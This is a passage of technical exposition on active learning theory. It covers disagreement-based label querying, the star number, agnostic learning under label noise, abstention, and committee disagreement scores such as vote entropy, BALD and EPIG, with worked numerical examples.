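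Infinite classes need one more step. Tosh follows CAL item by item and uses the fact that its requested and deduced labels together form an ordinary random sample with correct labels. Passive learning theory applies to such a sample. For a class of VC dimension d, it shows that after t items every remaining classifier has an error of at most about (d ln t)/t. The next item is then in dispute with a probability of at most about θ(d ln t)/t. Summing over all the items needed to reach an error of ε gives a number of labels of order

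θ × d × log(1/ε),

apart from further logarithmic factors. Passive learning needs at least on the order of d/ε. An aggressive learner has no such shortcut to the passive theory, because it keeps an unrepresentative selection of items and leaves the rest without labels.

The bound gives an exponential reduction in labels compared with passive learning when θ is a modest constant, but it is no better than the passive learning bound when θ approaches 1/ε.

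### When nearly every item stays in dispute

θ becomes very large for the narrow interval. The table assumes uniform data and an interval in the middle of the line. Its last column gives the average number of labels CAL requests among the first 10,000 items, found by adding up the probability that each item is in dispute when it arrives.

| True classifier | Disagreement coefficient | Labels requested among 10,000 items |
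|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 2 | 18 |
| Interval covering 20% | 5 | 35 |
| Interval covering 1% | 100 | 119 |
| Interval covering 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| No positive items | unlimited | 10,000 |

Finding one positive item takes 1/w requests on average, and finding the two ends afterwards takes a few dozen at most. Most of the labels go into finding the ends for the interval covering 20%, and into finding the first positive item for the two narrower intervals. In the last row, no positive item turns up, so the region of disagreement never shrinks and CAL becomes passive learning. Hanneke gives the same example with rectangles in a plane.

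A better rule would not help here, because Dasgupta proved that for some intervals every active learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels. He divides the line into 1/ε slots that each hold a fraction ε of the data, and supposes that the positive items fill one slot chosen at random. A negative label rules out only the slot it came from, so a learner must query roughly half of the slots, whatever order it uses, to find the positive one with probability one half.

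The 1/ε labels mostly serve to rule out an undiscovered positive slot. If the data contain no positive items, a classifier that labels everything negative is perfect before the first query, but the learner needs the labels to confirm this. It can skip them if it doesn't have to certify its error and can tolerate being wrong about the rare slot.

Linear separators can have the same problem as intervals. Suppose the items lie on a circle and a straight line separates positives from negatives. A line that cuts off a small arc is as hard to find as a short interval. If i is the share of the data on the smaller side of the line, then in Dasgupta's analysis it takes about 1/i random labels to find an item on each side, and about log(1/ε) more to locate the boundary by bisection. So with the same data and hypothesis class, an even split is easy to learn, while a split of one in a thousand needs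 about 1,000 labels. This is also why the earlier guarantee for linear separators requires the boundary to pass properly through the data.

### The star number

The slots have the same structure as every hard case of this kind. One classifier labels everything negative, and each of many others differs from it in a single place of its own. They form a star, with the all-negative classifier at the centre and the others at the ends of the spokes. When the all-negative classifier is right, each label rules out only one of the others.

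In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, Hanneke and Yang (2014) used this picture to define the *star number*, which depends only on the hypothesis class. It is the largest number s for which there are s items and s + 1 classifiers h₀, h₁, …, hₛ such that, for each i from 1 to s, hᵢ differs from h₀ on the i-th item and agrees with it on the other items. If there is no largest such number, the star number is infinite.

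For cut-offs, s = 2. With three items on a line, moving the cut-off can change the label of only the item just below it or only the item just above it, but changing the third item's label also changes one of those. For intervals, s is infinite because a short interval can contain any single item and exclude the rest, however many there are. It is also infinite for straight lines in a plane, because a line can separate any single item on a circle from the others.

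Before 2014 the theory had several rival measures of how hard a problem is for active learning, each with its own bounds. Besides the disagreement coefficient, two of them are:

- The *version space compression set size*, which Wiener and colleagues use, is the smallest number of labelled items that determine the same version space as the full set. It is 2 for cut-offs, because the items on either side of the gap are enough. CAL always requests at least this many labels, and with high probability it exceeds the largest such value along the way only by logarithmic factors.
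- The *splitting index* ρ, from Dasgupta, concerns pairs of classifiers that are too far apart to leave both in the version space. It is the share of such pairs that a well-chosen item is sure to eliminate, whatever its label turns out to be. The number of labels needed lies between about 1/ρ and d/ρ, apart from logarithmic factors.

On a star with the data spread evenly over its s items and h₀ as the correct classifier, the disagreement coefficient, the size of the compression set and 1/ρ all equal s. Each of the other classifiers has an error of 1/s, and together they disagree with h₀ on every item, so the disagreement coefficient is 1 divided by 1/s, or s. Each label removes a classifier that no other label can remove, so the compression set contains all s items. A query whose label agrees with h₀ eliminates only one of the s other classifiers, so 1/ρ is also s.

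This calculation shows that each measure can be as large as the star number s. Hanneke and Yang prove the harder converse, that none of them can exceed it. On the least favourable data, almost every measure in the earlier literature equals s exactly, so measures that had seemed to describe different difficulties all describe a star in the worst case.

Dasgupta's argument about slots also carries over. For the least favourable data, any learner needs at least on the order of s or 1/ε labels, whichever is smaller. An infinite star number therefore rules out an exponential saving that holds for all data, and Hanneke and Yang note that most hypothesis classes of interest seem to be in this position. (Labels with noise change the picture, in some respects for the better.)

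The star number limits what can be guaranteed before seeing the data, but a particular data set may be easier. For example, linear separators through the centre of a sphere have an infinite star number in three or more dimensions, yet on uniform data their disagreement coefficient is only about 2.5√d, where d is the dimension.

### The cost of heeding a single dissenter

CAL wastes some labels even on problems where a large saving is possible. For linear separators in 100 dimensions, the boundaries that differ from the correct one on at most a small fraction r of the data together disagree on about 25r of it, but any two of them differ on at most 2r. If CAL picks a random item from this region of disagreement, two randomly chosen boundaries therefore agree on it at least 92% of the time. In most cases, only a few boundaries, tilted in a particular direction, disagree with the rest. CAL still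 requests the label, and the likely answer eliminates only those few.

CAL's label bound grows with the dimension d as d√d, because θ contributes an extra factor of √d. Dasgupta finds a splitting index of 1/8 for the same problem, which gives a bound that grows only as d. Both are upper bounds, so the gap does not prove that CAL uses √d times too many labels, though Hanneke confirms that disagreement-based learning is sometimes not optimal. Dasgupta calls his own learner "hopelessly intractable", and it is not a practical substitute for CAL because it has to compare vast numbers of pairs of classifiers.

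Another of Dasgupta's examples shows the waste more clearly. The items again lie on a circle, and a line cuts off a thousandth of them. The set also includes a very few items of a second kind, whose labels depend only on the line's direction, not its distance from the centre. Every possible line splits these rare items in half. A learner can ignore the ordinary items at first and bisect the rare ones to find the direction. The direction shows where the small arc must be, and a second bisection finds its ends. This takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels, a few dozen instead of about 1,000.

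CAL can't wait for the rare items, because it requests the label of every disputed item as it arrives, and nearly every ordinary item is disputed. If one item in 100,000 is rare, CAL will usually have found the arc from the labels of ordinary items long before the first rare one arrives. However, a learner that does wait must search through an enormous number of unlabelled items to collect enough rare ones.

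Querying a point when only one classifier disagrees with the rest has some merit, because that classifier may be correct. CAL's guarantee holds whichever classifier in the class is the true one, whereas the guarantee for query by committee depends on the prior.

CAL saves no labels when its classifiers are flexible enough to fit any set of labels, as a large neural network can be. For any new item, some setting of the network's weights fits all the labels so far and classifies the item as positive, while another fits them and classifies it as negative. Every unlabelled item is therefore in the region of disagreement, and CAL requests every label. A handful of networks trained on those same labels would still agree on many items and differ on others, so a learner using such classifiers has to measure how much its committee disagrees, not just whether any disagreement is possible.

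## Label savings when labels are noisy or no model is perfect

CAL treats every label from the oracle as final, so one wrong label can make it permanently discard the correct model. In the earlier cut-off problem, where the true cut-off is 0.37, suppose the first item is 0.60 and the oracle mistakenly labels it negative. CAL removes every cut-off at or below 0.60, including the right one. All the remaining cut-offs label everything up to 0.60 negative, so CAL infers those labels and never makes a request that could expose the mistake. It requests labels only for items above 0.60, all of which are positive, and ends up with a cut-off just above 0.60 and an error of about 0.23.

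The learner gets no sign that this has happened. CAL requests a point's label only when the remaining classifiers disagree about it, so either answer is consistent with at least one of them and the version space never becomes empty. Late mistakes do little harm because the remaining classifiers are already close to the best one, but early mistakes can do serious damage.

Even if the expert labels every item correctly, the best classifier can be eliminated when no classifier in the class is perfect. Suppose the items between 0.60 and 0.61 are negative and all other items above 0.37 are positive. The best cut-off is still 0.37, with an error of 0.01, but a single correct label from between 0.60 and 0.61 eliminates that cut-off.

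### Discarding classifiers on statistical evidence

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford proposed the first general remedy in 2006. Their algorithm, A² (for "agnostic active"), requests labels for a batch of random items from the region of disagreement and estimates the error of every remaining classifier on them. It puts a confidence interval around each estimate, a range that contains the true error with high probability. It discards a classifier only if the lower end of its interval lies above the upper end of another classifier's interval, and then repeats on the smaller region. As long as every interval contains the true error, A² keeps the best classifier, because no other classifier has a lower true error.

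Suppose there are 1,000 evenly spaced cut-offs and the expert mislabels each item with probability 0.1. On uniform data, a cut-off at a distance w from 0.37 then has an error of 0.1 + 0.8w. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the truth, about 2,100 labels put all 1,000 estimates within 0.05 of the true errors with 95% probability. A² then discards every cut-off whose error exceeds the best by more than 0.2, which means every cut-off more than 0.25 away from 0.37. At most half of the line stays in dispute, and another 2,100 or so labels from that half cut it in half again. The number of labels still grows as log(1/ε), but each halving now costs many labels instead of one or two. (Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, so the real cost is lower.)

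A² only has to compare the error rates of classifiers. Outside the region of disagreement, all the remaining classifiers make the same mistakes, which cancel in any comparison. For some classes of classifiers, A² can therefore find one whose error is within ε of the best with fewer labels than it would take to estimate that classifier's error to within ε. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) notes that A² provably never does significantly worse than passive learning.

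In 2007 Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni replaced the intervals with a noise-tolerant version of the two training runs that test whether an item is in dispute. Each run produces a classifier that must fit all the labels the learner has deduced so far, while making as few mistakes as possible on the labels it has requested. If one classifier makes clearly more mistakes than the other, the learner adopts the other's label for the item; otherwise it requests the label. *Activized Learning* (2011) credits this method with a new standard of simplicity. Its label bound is also better, growing with the disagreement coefficient θ, while the earlier bound for A² grew with θ². For linear separators in 100 dimensions, where θ is about 25, that is a factor of 25 instead of 625.

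### Correcting for the choice of items

A learner that chooses which items to have labeled can't compare classifiers simply by counting their mistakes on those items. Suppose that of every 1,000 items, 900 look ordinary to the learner and 100 doubtful. It requests labels for all the doubtful items and a random tenth of the ordinary ones, or 190 in total. Classifier A errs on 10% of the ordinary items and none of the doubtful ones, so it makes 90 mistakes per 1,000 items. Classifier B errs on half of the doubtful items and none of the ordinary ones, so it makes 50. But on the 190 labeled items, A makes about 9 mistakes and B makes 50, so a learner that counts mistakes picks A even though B is more accurate overall.

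The remedy is to count each ordinary label ten times, since the learner had only a one in ten chance of requesting it. A then scores 90 and B scores 50, as they should. In 2009 Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built a general method on this correction. When item t arrives, the learner sets a probability qₜ of requesting its label and makes a random draw. If it does request the label, the label gets the weight 1/qₜ. After n items, the estimated error of a classifier is

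(1/n) × the sum of 1/qₜ over the requested items that it mislabels.

The estimate is right on average because each item that enters the sum with probability qₜ is weighted by 1/qₜ. If that probability is zero for items on which the classifiers differ, no weight can correct the estimate. In Dasgupta's four-group example, the neglected group held 5% of the data. Even a one in ten chance of requesting each label in that group would have given the learner a label from it about once every 200 items.

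An item selected with probability 0.001 counts as 1,000 items, so a few such selections can change the estimate substantially. Beygelzimer and colleagues limit this effect by basing qₜ on the largest difference between the losses of any two remaining classifiers on the item, where a loss is a numerical penalty for a bad prediction. An item then gets a large weight only when the differences that the weight multiplies are small.

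A year later, *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) removed the version space from the method. For each new item, the learner trains the best classifier it can on the reweighted labels, then the best one that gives the item the opposite label. If the second does almost as well as the first, the learner always requests the label. Otherwise, the probability of a request falls as the gap between them grows. The reweighted labels also give unbiased error estimates for types of classifier other than the one used to choose them, so a project can still use its old labels if it later switches to another type of model.

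### Three kinds of noise

The number of labels these methods save depends on where the noise is. Let p(x) be the probability that item x receives a positive label. The best possible classifier labels x positive when p(x) is at least 1/2, and the best label is hard to determine when p(x) is close to 1/2.

*Bounded noise*, also called Massart noise, keeps p(x) at least some fixed distance γ from 1/2 for every item. An expert who mislabels a random 10% of items produces bounded noise with γ = 0.4. *Tsybakov noise* allows items arbitrarily close to a coin flip, provided they are rare, as when an expert errs mostly on borderline cases. The share of items with p(x) within t of 1/2 must be at most

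a′ × t^(α/(1 − α)) for every t above 0,

where a′ is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. The lower α is, the more near-coin-flips the condition allows. Both definitions also require that the best possible classifier belongs to the hypothesis class. *Agnostic noise* drops every condition, including that one, and η then stands for the error of the best classifier in the class. From here on ε means excess error, the amount by which the learner's error exceeds η.

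Passive learning under Tsybakov noise needs on the order of d/ε^(2 − α) labels, where d is the VC dimension. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) proved this by removing a logarithmic factor that had separated the upper and lower bounds for twenty years. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the expression gives 1,000 labels as α approaches 1, 10,000 at α = 1/2 and 100,000 as α approaches 0. The last figure matches the worst-case agnostic bound of order d/ε², for which *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) contains a proof.

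An active learner keeps its exponential saving on cut-offs under bounded noise, as in the A² example, but the saving is only polynomial when p(x) passes smoothly through 1/2. If p(x) = 1/2 + (x − 0.37) near the true cut-off, which is Tsybakov noise with α = 1/2, a cut-off that is off by w has an excess error of w². Reaching an excess error of 0.0001 therefore requires finding the cut-off to within 0.01. At that distance the expert labels an item positive 51% of the time, and it takes about 10,000 labels to tell 51% from 50%. An active learner can request all of them near the cut-off. In a random sample only one label in 50 comes from there, so passive learning needs about half a million. In general the active learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels and the passive one 1/ε^1.5.

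Noise also reduces the differences between hypothesis classes. Hanneke and Yang proved that under Tsybakov noise, active learning eventually needs fewer labels than passive learning for every class of finite VC dimension, even those with an infinite star number, for which the noise-free theory guarantees no saving. When the noise is heavy, all classes with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels. Bounded noise is more like the noise-free case, in that a saving is guaranteed only if the star number is well below (1 − 2β)d/ε, where β is the highest probability of a wrong label. With d = 10, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that threshold is 800, compared with 1,000 without noise.

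### The price of a small excess error

In the agnostic case there is a floor that no choice of questions can get under. Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that the number of labels can grow as (η/ε)², and Beygelzimer and colleagues raised the bound to the order of

d × (η/ε)².

A small construction shows why. It has d items that the class can label in every combination, and they equally share a 2η fraction of the data. Each item's label is nearly a coin flip, with probability 1/2 + γ of one label and 1/2 − γ of the other, and the learner isn't told which is more likely. The rest of the data has no noise. Getting a quarter of the d items wrong adds γη of excess error, which equals ε if an adversary sets γ = ε/η. The learner must then find the more likely label for most of the items. Each takes about 1/γ² = (η/ε)² labels, however the learner chooses its queries, because only repeated labels of an item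 give evidence of which label is more likely.

In the same construction, an active learner can request every label on the d difficult items, while only a fraction 2η of a passive learner's sample falls on them. Passive learning therefore needs on the order of dη/ε² labels, about 1/η times as many as active learning.

For target errors around η or above, the bound is no more than about d labels and gets in nobody's way. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford showed that for cut-offs A² needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels while ε is above 16η. Below η the picture changes quickly, since halving ε quadruples the bound. With d = 10 and η = 0.05, the bound is 10 labels for an excess error of 0.05, 250 for 0.01 and 25,000 for 0.001. A noise-free problem with an exponential saving would need roughly d log₂(1/ε), or 43, 66 and 100 labels. The two expressions cross near ε = 0.02. So if the best available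 classifier errs on 5% of items, the exponential saving is available for getting down to a total error of 7% or so, and beyond that point the cost climbs steeply. (All these figures ignore constant factors.)

### Is the disagreement coefficient the right measure?

The lower bound doesn't contain θ, but for years every general upper bound contained θ or a related quantity. According to *Rates of convergence in active learning*, Hanneke's 2007 analysis found that θ characterizes the worst-case convergence of A². That result covers only A², and a different algorithm might do better on the same data. Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* that the only justification for the coefficient came from minimax lower bounds, which concern the least favourable data and don't establish how many labels any particular data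 set requires.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2014), in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning*, replaced CAL's rule of requesting a label whenever even one surviving classifier disagrees with the others. Their learner passes each item to a predictor that may answer positive, answer negative or abstain. The predictor must rarely disagree with any surviving classifier on the items it answers. The learner requests labels only where the predictor abstains, which is a chosen part of the region of disagreement. For linear separators, this removes the extra √d factor in CAL's bound. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) uses the same approach to obtain error bounds that grow only in proportion to the dimension when the data have a smooth, single-peaked distribution.

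*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) compares the learner with the best possible one instead of using a formula for difficulty. Its algorithm works for any finite class H of classifiers and any distribution of items. If some algorithm can reach an error of order η with m* labels, this one reaches an error of order η with at most about m* log|H| labels, where |H| is the number of classifiers in H. It extends Dasgupta's idea of choosing items that split the surviving classifiers well. Price and Zhou also prove that improving on the log|H| factor is NP-hard in general, so no fast algorithm can do so for every class unless P = NP.

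The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the scale of the problem. In the earlier example of a line that cuts off a thousandth of a circle, a learner that used the rare informative items needed a few dozen labels, and CAL needed about 1,000. With a million candidate lines, the factor log₂|H| is 20, so a competitive learner might need 600 labels, a modest saving over CAL. If the arc covers a millionth of the circle and there are 10¹² lines, it might need a few thousand labels against CAL's million. The guarantee is also limited because an error "of order η" can be several times η. Price and Zhou's result therefore doesn't cover the range where the learner wants to get within a small ε of the best classifier, which is where noise adds most to the number of labels needed.

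*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) gives a new algorithm for that range. The leading term of the algorithm's label bound, which dominates as ε becomes small, does not include the disagreement coefficient or any similar quantity. This term is smaller than the leading term for passive learning by a factor proportional to η for every hypothesis class, and it matches the lower bound d(η/ε)². Whether every class could benefit in this way had been an open question for about twenty years.

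The central idea is to isolate the noisy part of the data. Hanneke and his co-authors explain a similar technique for passive learning in their 2026 paper. Suppose two classifiers have almost the same low error but disagree on a large region. Every label in that region contradicts exactly one of them, so each must be wrong on about half of it, and the labels there are little better than coin flips for choosing between the two. Their low error also limits the region's size, to at most about 10% of the data if both classifiers err on 5% of all items. The learner treats such regions separately. On the remaining data, classifiers that disagree substantially also differ clearly in error, as they would under bounded noise, so telling them apart takes far fewer labels.

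The table below lists the leading terms for d = 10 and η = 0.05, again without constants. The last column is the number of labels passive learning would need with no noise, which gives a scale for the smaller terms in the bounds.

| Excess error ε | Passive, dη/ε² | Active, dη²/ε² | Noise-free passive, d/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 200 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
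| 0.0001 | 50 million | 2.5 million | 100,000 |

At an excess error of 0.01, the leading terms differ by a factor of 20, but the smaller terms reduce this gain. For a class with an infinite star number, even noise-free active learning can need on the order of 1/ε labels, or 100 here, so any guarantee that holds for all data must include a further term of at least that size. If that term were as large as d/ε, it would add 1,000 labels to each total, four times the active leading term. Active learning would then need 1,250 labels and passive learning 6,000, a gain of about five, and unfavourable constants could shrink it more. A term of size d/ε remains the largest part of the active total until ε falls below η², which is 0.0025 in this example.

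So "always better" is a claim about small excess errors, and it doesn't contradict the narrow interval example, where active learning saved no labels. In that example η is zero, so both leading terms vanish and only the smaller terms remain. At the other extreme, when the best classifier errs on 40% of items, the factor 1/η is just 2.5. The advantage seems to be most useful in between, when the best classifier is good but imperfect and the learned classifier's error needs to be very close to that of the best one.

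### Letting the classifier abstain

Many of the extra labels needed because of noise go to items for which the answer barely matters. Suppose the data consist of one item repeated endlessly, which the expert labels positive either 51% or 49% of the time. Finding out which takes about 10,000 labels, but the right answer lowers the error only from 51% to 49%. A learner that queries items on which its classifiers disagree will keep requesting labels for such an item, behaviour that researchers call noise-seeking.

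Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, let the final classifier abstain for a penalty slightly below the expected error of a random guess. If the penalty is 0.45, abstaining on the repeated item has a lower expected loss than either answer, and the learner only has to establish that p(x) is within 0.05 of 1/2. About 400 labels are enough for that, however small an excess error the user wants.

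Zhu and Nowak's algorithm estimates a range for p(x) from the labels so far. If the range lies entirely on one side of 1/2, the better answer is clear. If it lies entirely within 0.05 of 1/2, the classifier abstains. The learner requests a label only when neither holds. Zhu and Nowak prove that the number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε), without assuming that noisy items are rare. This restores the exponential saving over passive learning, and also over active learning without abstention.

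The guarantee avoids the lower bound by changing what counts as an error, which is a problem if someone needs an answer for every item. But the proof ensures that the classifier abstains only on items whose labels are close to coin flips, so replacing its abstentions with random guesses adds little error. With those guesses, and under the standard noise conditions, the method recovers the best guarantees known for classifiers that always answer. A more serious restriction is that the basic theorem needs a family of models that can represent p(x) correctly, though Zhu and Nowak extend the method to models that are somewhat wrong.

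### Which of these algorithms can run

A² needs a confidence interval for every remaining classifier, which is manageable for 1,000 cut-offs but infeasible for neural networks. Price and Zhou's algorithm also works with an explicit finite class, and the number of linear separators in a fine grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Hanneke's 2025 result settles how many labels are enough, but not how to compute quickly which labels to request. The related algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues searches for pairs of nearly optimal classifiers that disagree widely, and ordinary training doesn't perform that search.

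The method of Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni needs only training runs, but each run must fit all the deduced labels and make as few mistakes as possible on the others. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* drops the deduced labels, so its method works with many standard learning programs. The algorithm of Katz-Samuels and colleagues also needs only a routine that minimizes training error, and it beat earlier agnostic methods on image classification data. Zhu and Nowak's algorithm needs a routine that fits probabilities, which is closer to what most machine learning software does.

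Even these methods must be approximated in practice. For linear separators, finding the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on noisy labels is NP-hard. Practical programs minimize a smoother penalty instead, so proofs that assume the number of mistakes is minimized exactly don't strictly apply to the classifiers they find.

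## How to measure disagreement in a committee

For almost any item, some neural network can predict a different label, so practical learners train a few models and rank the items by how strongly the models' predictions disagree. Two reasonable ways of scoring disagreement can produce different rankings, so the choice of score affects which items the expert is asked to label.

### Counting votes

Dagan and Engelson (1995), in *Committee-Based Sampling for Training Probabilistic Classifiers*, applied the committee idea to part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Their score, *vote entropy*, measures how evenly the votes spread over the possible labels. Each of the k members votes for the label to which it gives the highest probability. If V(c) members vote for label c, the vote entropy is

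−Σ (V(c)/k) log₂(V(c)/k),

where the sum runs over the labels that received a vote. The score is zero if all members agree. With four members, a three-to-one split scores 0.81 bits, an even split between two labels 1 bit, and four different labels 2 bits.

*Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 2011; first published in 1999) divides the score by its largest possible value so that it ranges from 0 to 1. The learner can then request a label for every example whose score exceeds a threshold, or request each label with a probability proportional to the example's score, as the 1995 method did. With two members, the threshold rule matches the one in the original query by committee.

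Duplicate members distort the vote count. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick, 2025) uses committees of decision trees, many of which look different but classify every item identically. If nine of ten trees are versions of one rule and the tenth classifies an item differently, the vote entropy is only 0.47 bits. Nguyen and colleagues keep one tree per rule, which raises the entropy to 1 bit.

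### Comparing the probabilities behind the votes

A member that gives a label a probability of 0.51 casts the same vote as one that gives it 0.99. McCallum and Nigam (1998), in *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, therefore compared the members' full predictions. Let Pₘ(c) be the probability that member m gives to label c, and P̄(c) the average of these probabilities over the committee. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of a member from the average is

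D(Pₘ‖P̄) = Σ Pₘ(c) log₂(Pₘ(c)/P̄(c)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a member's predicted distribution Pₘ from the committee's average distribution P̄ is the average number of extra bits per message that a sender needs when the messages follow Pₘ but the code was designed for P̄. The committee's score is the mean of this divergence over all members, also known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

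The score has a simpler form. The logarithm of the ratio is log₂Pₘ(c) − log₂P̄(c), so the sum splits in two. Averaged over the members, the first part is minus their mean entropy. In the second part, log₂P̄(c) is the same for every member, so averaging turns Pₘ(c) into P̄(c) and leaves the entropy of the average prediction. Writing H for entropy,

average divergence = H(P̄) − (1/k) Σ H(Pₘ).

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derived the right-hand side differently and named it BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. They wanted to query the item whose label was expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters the most. Calculating this directly requires updating the model for every item and every possible label, or 20,000 updates for 10,000 items with two possible labels each. The rearranged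 formula uses only the current predictions. If every member is certain of its label, the member entropies are zero and the formula reduces to H(F), the information gain in the original query by committee.

### Three items and four members

The table gives the members' probabilities of a positive label for three items.

| Item | Predictions | Vote entropy | Entropy of the average | Mean entropy of members | Average divergence |
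|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 | 1 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| Split | 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| One-sided | 0.95, 0.95, 0.55, 0.55 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

Vote entropy gives the coin flip and the split item the same score, so either could go to the expert, but the one-sided item never would. Average divergence ranks the split item first, the one-sided item second and the coin flip last.

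The split item is the right one to label first. Suppose all four members start with equal weight and the expert labels the item positive. By Bayes' rule, the two members that predicted 0.95 then hold 95% of the weight. A positive label on the coin-flip item would move the weights only from 50:50 to 51:49.

The choice between the other two items depends partly on what the predictions are for. All four members label the one-sided item positive, so a user who needs only that label gains nothing on this item from another answer. But only two members give it a probability above 0.9, which matters to a surgeon who operates only above that threshold. Melville et al. (2005), in *Active Learning for Probability Estimation Using Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, used average divergence for such cases, where some mistakes are worse than others and the probabilities themselves must be accurate. Even a user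 who needs only labels may benefit, because a negative answer would move 90% of the weight to the two cautious members, and the two pairs may vote differently on other items. Labeling the coin flip would be almost useless for either purpose.

Argamon-Engelson and Dagan doubted that average divergence was any better than vote entropy. In their own example, four models estimate how often two coins land heads. The estimates are 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55 for a blue coin, and 0.48, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 for a green one. Vote entropy is higher for the blue coin (1 bit against 0.81), while average divergence is higher for the green one (0.12 bits against 0.007). A learner that uses vote entropy would therefore choose to flip the blue coin, although even the best prediction of how it lands would be barely better than guessing.

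Experiments suggest that the difference matters mainly when labels are noisy. Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with vote-based committees of 2 and 100 members. The committees did poorly on artificial data with a block of noisy items on the class boundary. On real data they often did only slightly worse than BALD, which had the best overall record of the nine methods tested.

Average divergence also depends on how well the members' probabilities match their accuracy. If overconfident members give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 where 0.51 and 0.49 would be right, an item that is nearly a coin flip gets the same score as one on which the members have good reason to disagree strongly. In *Using Unlabeled Data to Improve Text Classification*, Nigam (2001) acknowledges that his classifier's probabilities are inaccurate but defends using them because they still correlate somewhat with confidence.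 When probabilities don't correlate with confidence, using a simple vote instead loses little information.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The identity is often read as dividing uncertainty into two kinds. *Epistemic* uncertainty is doubt that more labels would remove, and *aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the label itself. On this reading, the entropy of the average prediction is the total, the members' mean entropy is the aleatoric part, and the average divergence is the epistemic part. The coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty, nearly all aleatoric. The split item also has 1 bit, of which 0.71 is epistemic. Houlsby and colleagues drew the same distinction between "observation" and "model" uncertainty, and argued that some methods keep querying noisy items near the boundary because they ignore it.

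How well the formula separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty depends on the committee. If all the members are undertrained in the same way and give an item a probability of 0.5, the formula classifies the full bit of uncertainty as aleatoric, although more labels might reduce it. If they are all confident and wrong, both the aleatoric and epistemic parts are close to zero.

### Numerical outputs

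When the label is a number, such as a temperature or the strength of a chemical bond, the usual score is the variance of the members' predictions, which is their average squared distance from the mean. For example, predictions of 18, 20, 20 and 22 degrees have a variance of 2.

Variance ranks items by information only if the noise in the answers is the same everywhere. The entropy of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prediction depends only on its variance, so if the members' predictions and the noise are both Gaussian, with variances s² and σ², the information gain is

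½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²).

An item with s² = 4 and σ² = 4 yields half a bit of information. An item with s² = 9 and σ² = 81 yields only about 0.08 bits, even though the committee members disagree more about it.

### Disputed items that do not matter

One way to avoid querying outliers is to multiply each item's disagreement by its density, a measure of how closely it resembles the rest of the pool. An unusual document with a divergence of 0.7 and a density of 0.1 then scores 0.07, while a typical one with a divergence of 0.3 and a density of 0.5 scores 0.15.

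Nigam tested density weighting with a committee of three that sorted posts from five internet discussion groups. The committee reached 51% accuracy after 30 labels with the weighting and 40 without it. A committee that filtered a stream needed 51 labels, and random selection needed 59. The first posts the weighted method selected were usually lists of frequently asked questions, which cover a whole group's vocabulary.

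Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that density is an imperfect guide to relevance. A rare item may share features with the items the model will later have to classify, and unusual images or texts can be hard to recognise from their density alone. They trace the problem to BALD's goal, which is to gain information about the model's parameters regardless of what the model is for. In one of their examples, the model is a smooth curve and only its values between 0 and 1 matter. Labels at distant, widely spaced points each yield half a bit of information, so 100 labels yield 50 bits, but almost none of that information is about the part that matters. The learner that kept refining its estimate of one cut-off while ignoring a second failed in the same way.

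Their alternative, *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG), measures how much an item's label would reduce uncertainty about the labels of the items that the model will have to predict:

EPIG(x) = average over target items x* of [H(y*) − expected H(y*) after learning y].

Here y is the label of the candidate x, and y* is the label of the target x*. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to a score that David MacKay proposed in 1992. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts EPIG to pretrained models for tabular data. It states that a candidate gives no information about a target exactly when none of the candidate's possible labels would change the prediction for that target.

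For example, suppose the candidate is the item that splits the four members, and their predictions for a target are also 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05. The candidate's label then gives 0.55 bits of information about the target's. If the predictions for the target are instead 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, the members who agree on the candidate are evenly split on the target, so the candidate's label gives no information about the target's. The candidate's average divergence is 0.71 in both cases.

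In simulations with a pool of 100,000 items and a budget of 50 labels, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD did far worse than random selection, while EPIG did well. BALD did worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more unusual items. On images of handwritten digits, EPIG's advantage was greatest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG kept its advantage even when the researchers used random items from the pool as targets.

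EPIG takes more computation in classification because it compares each candidate with a sample of targets. It also requires at least a rough idea of what the model will have to predict. Houlsby and colleagues defended using parameter information when nobody knows this in advance or when the model has to serve many purposes.

### Near-duplicates in a batch

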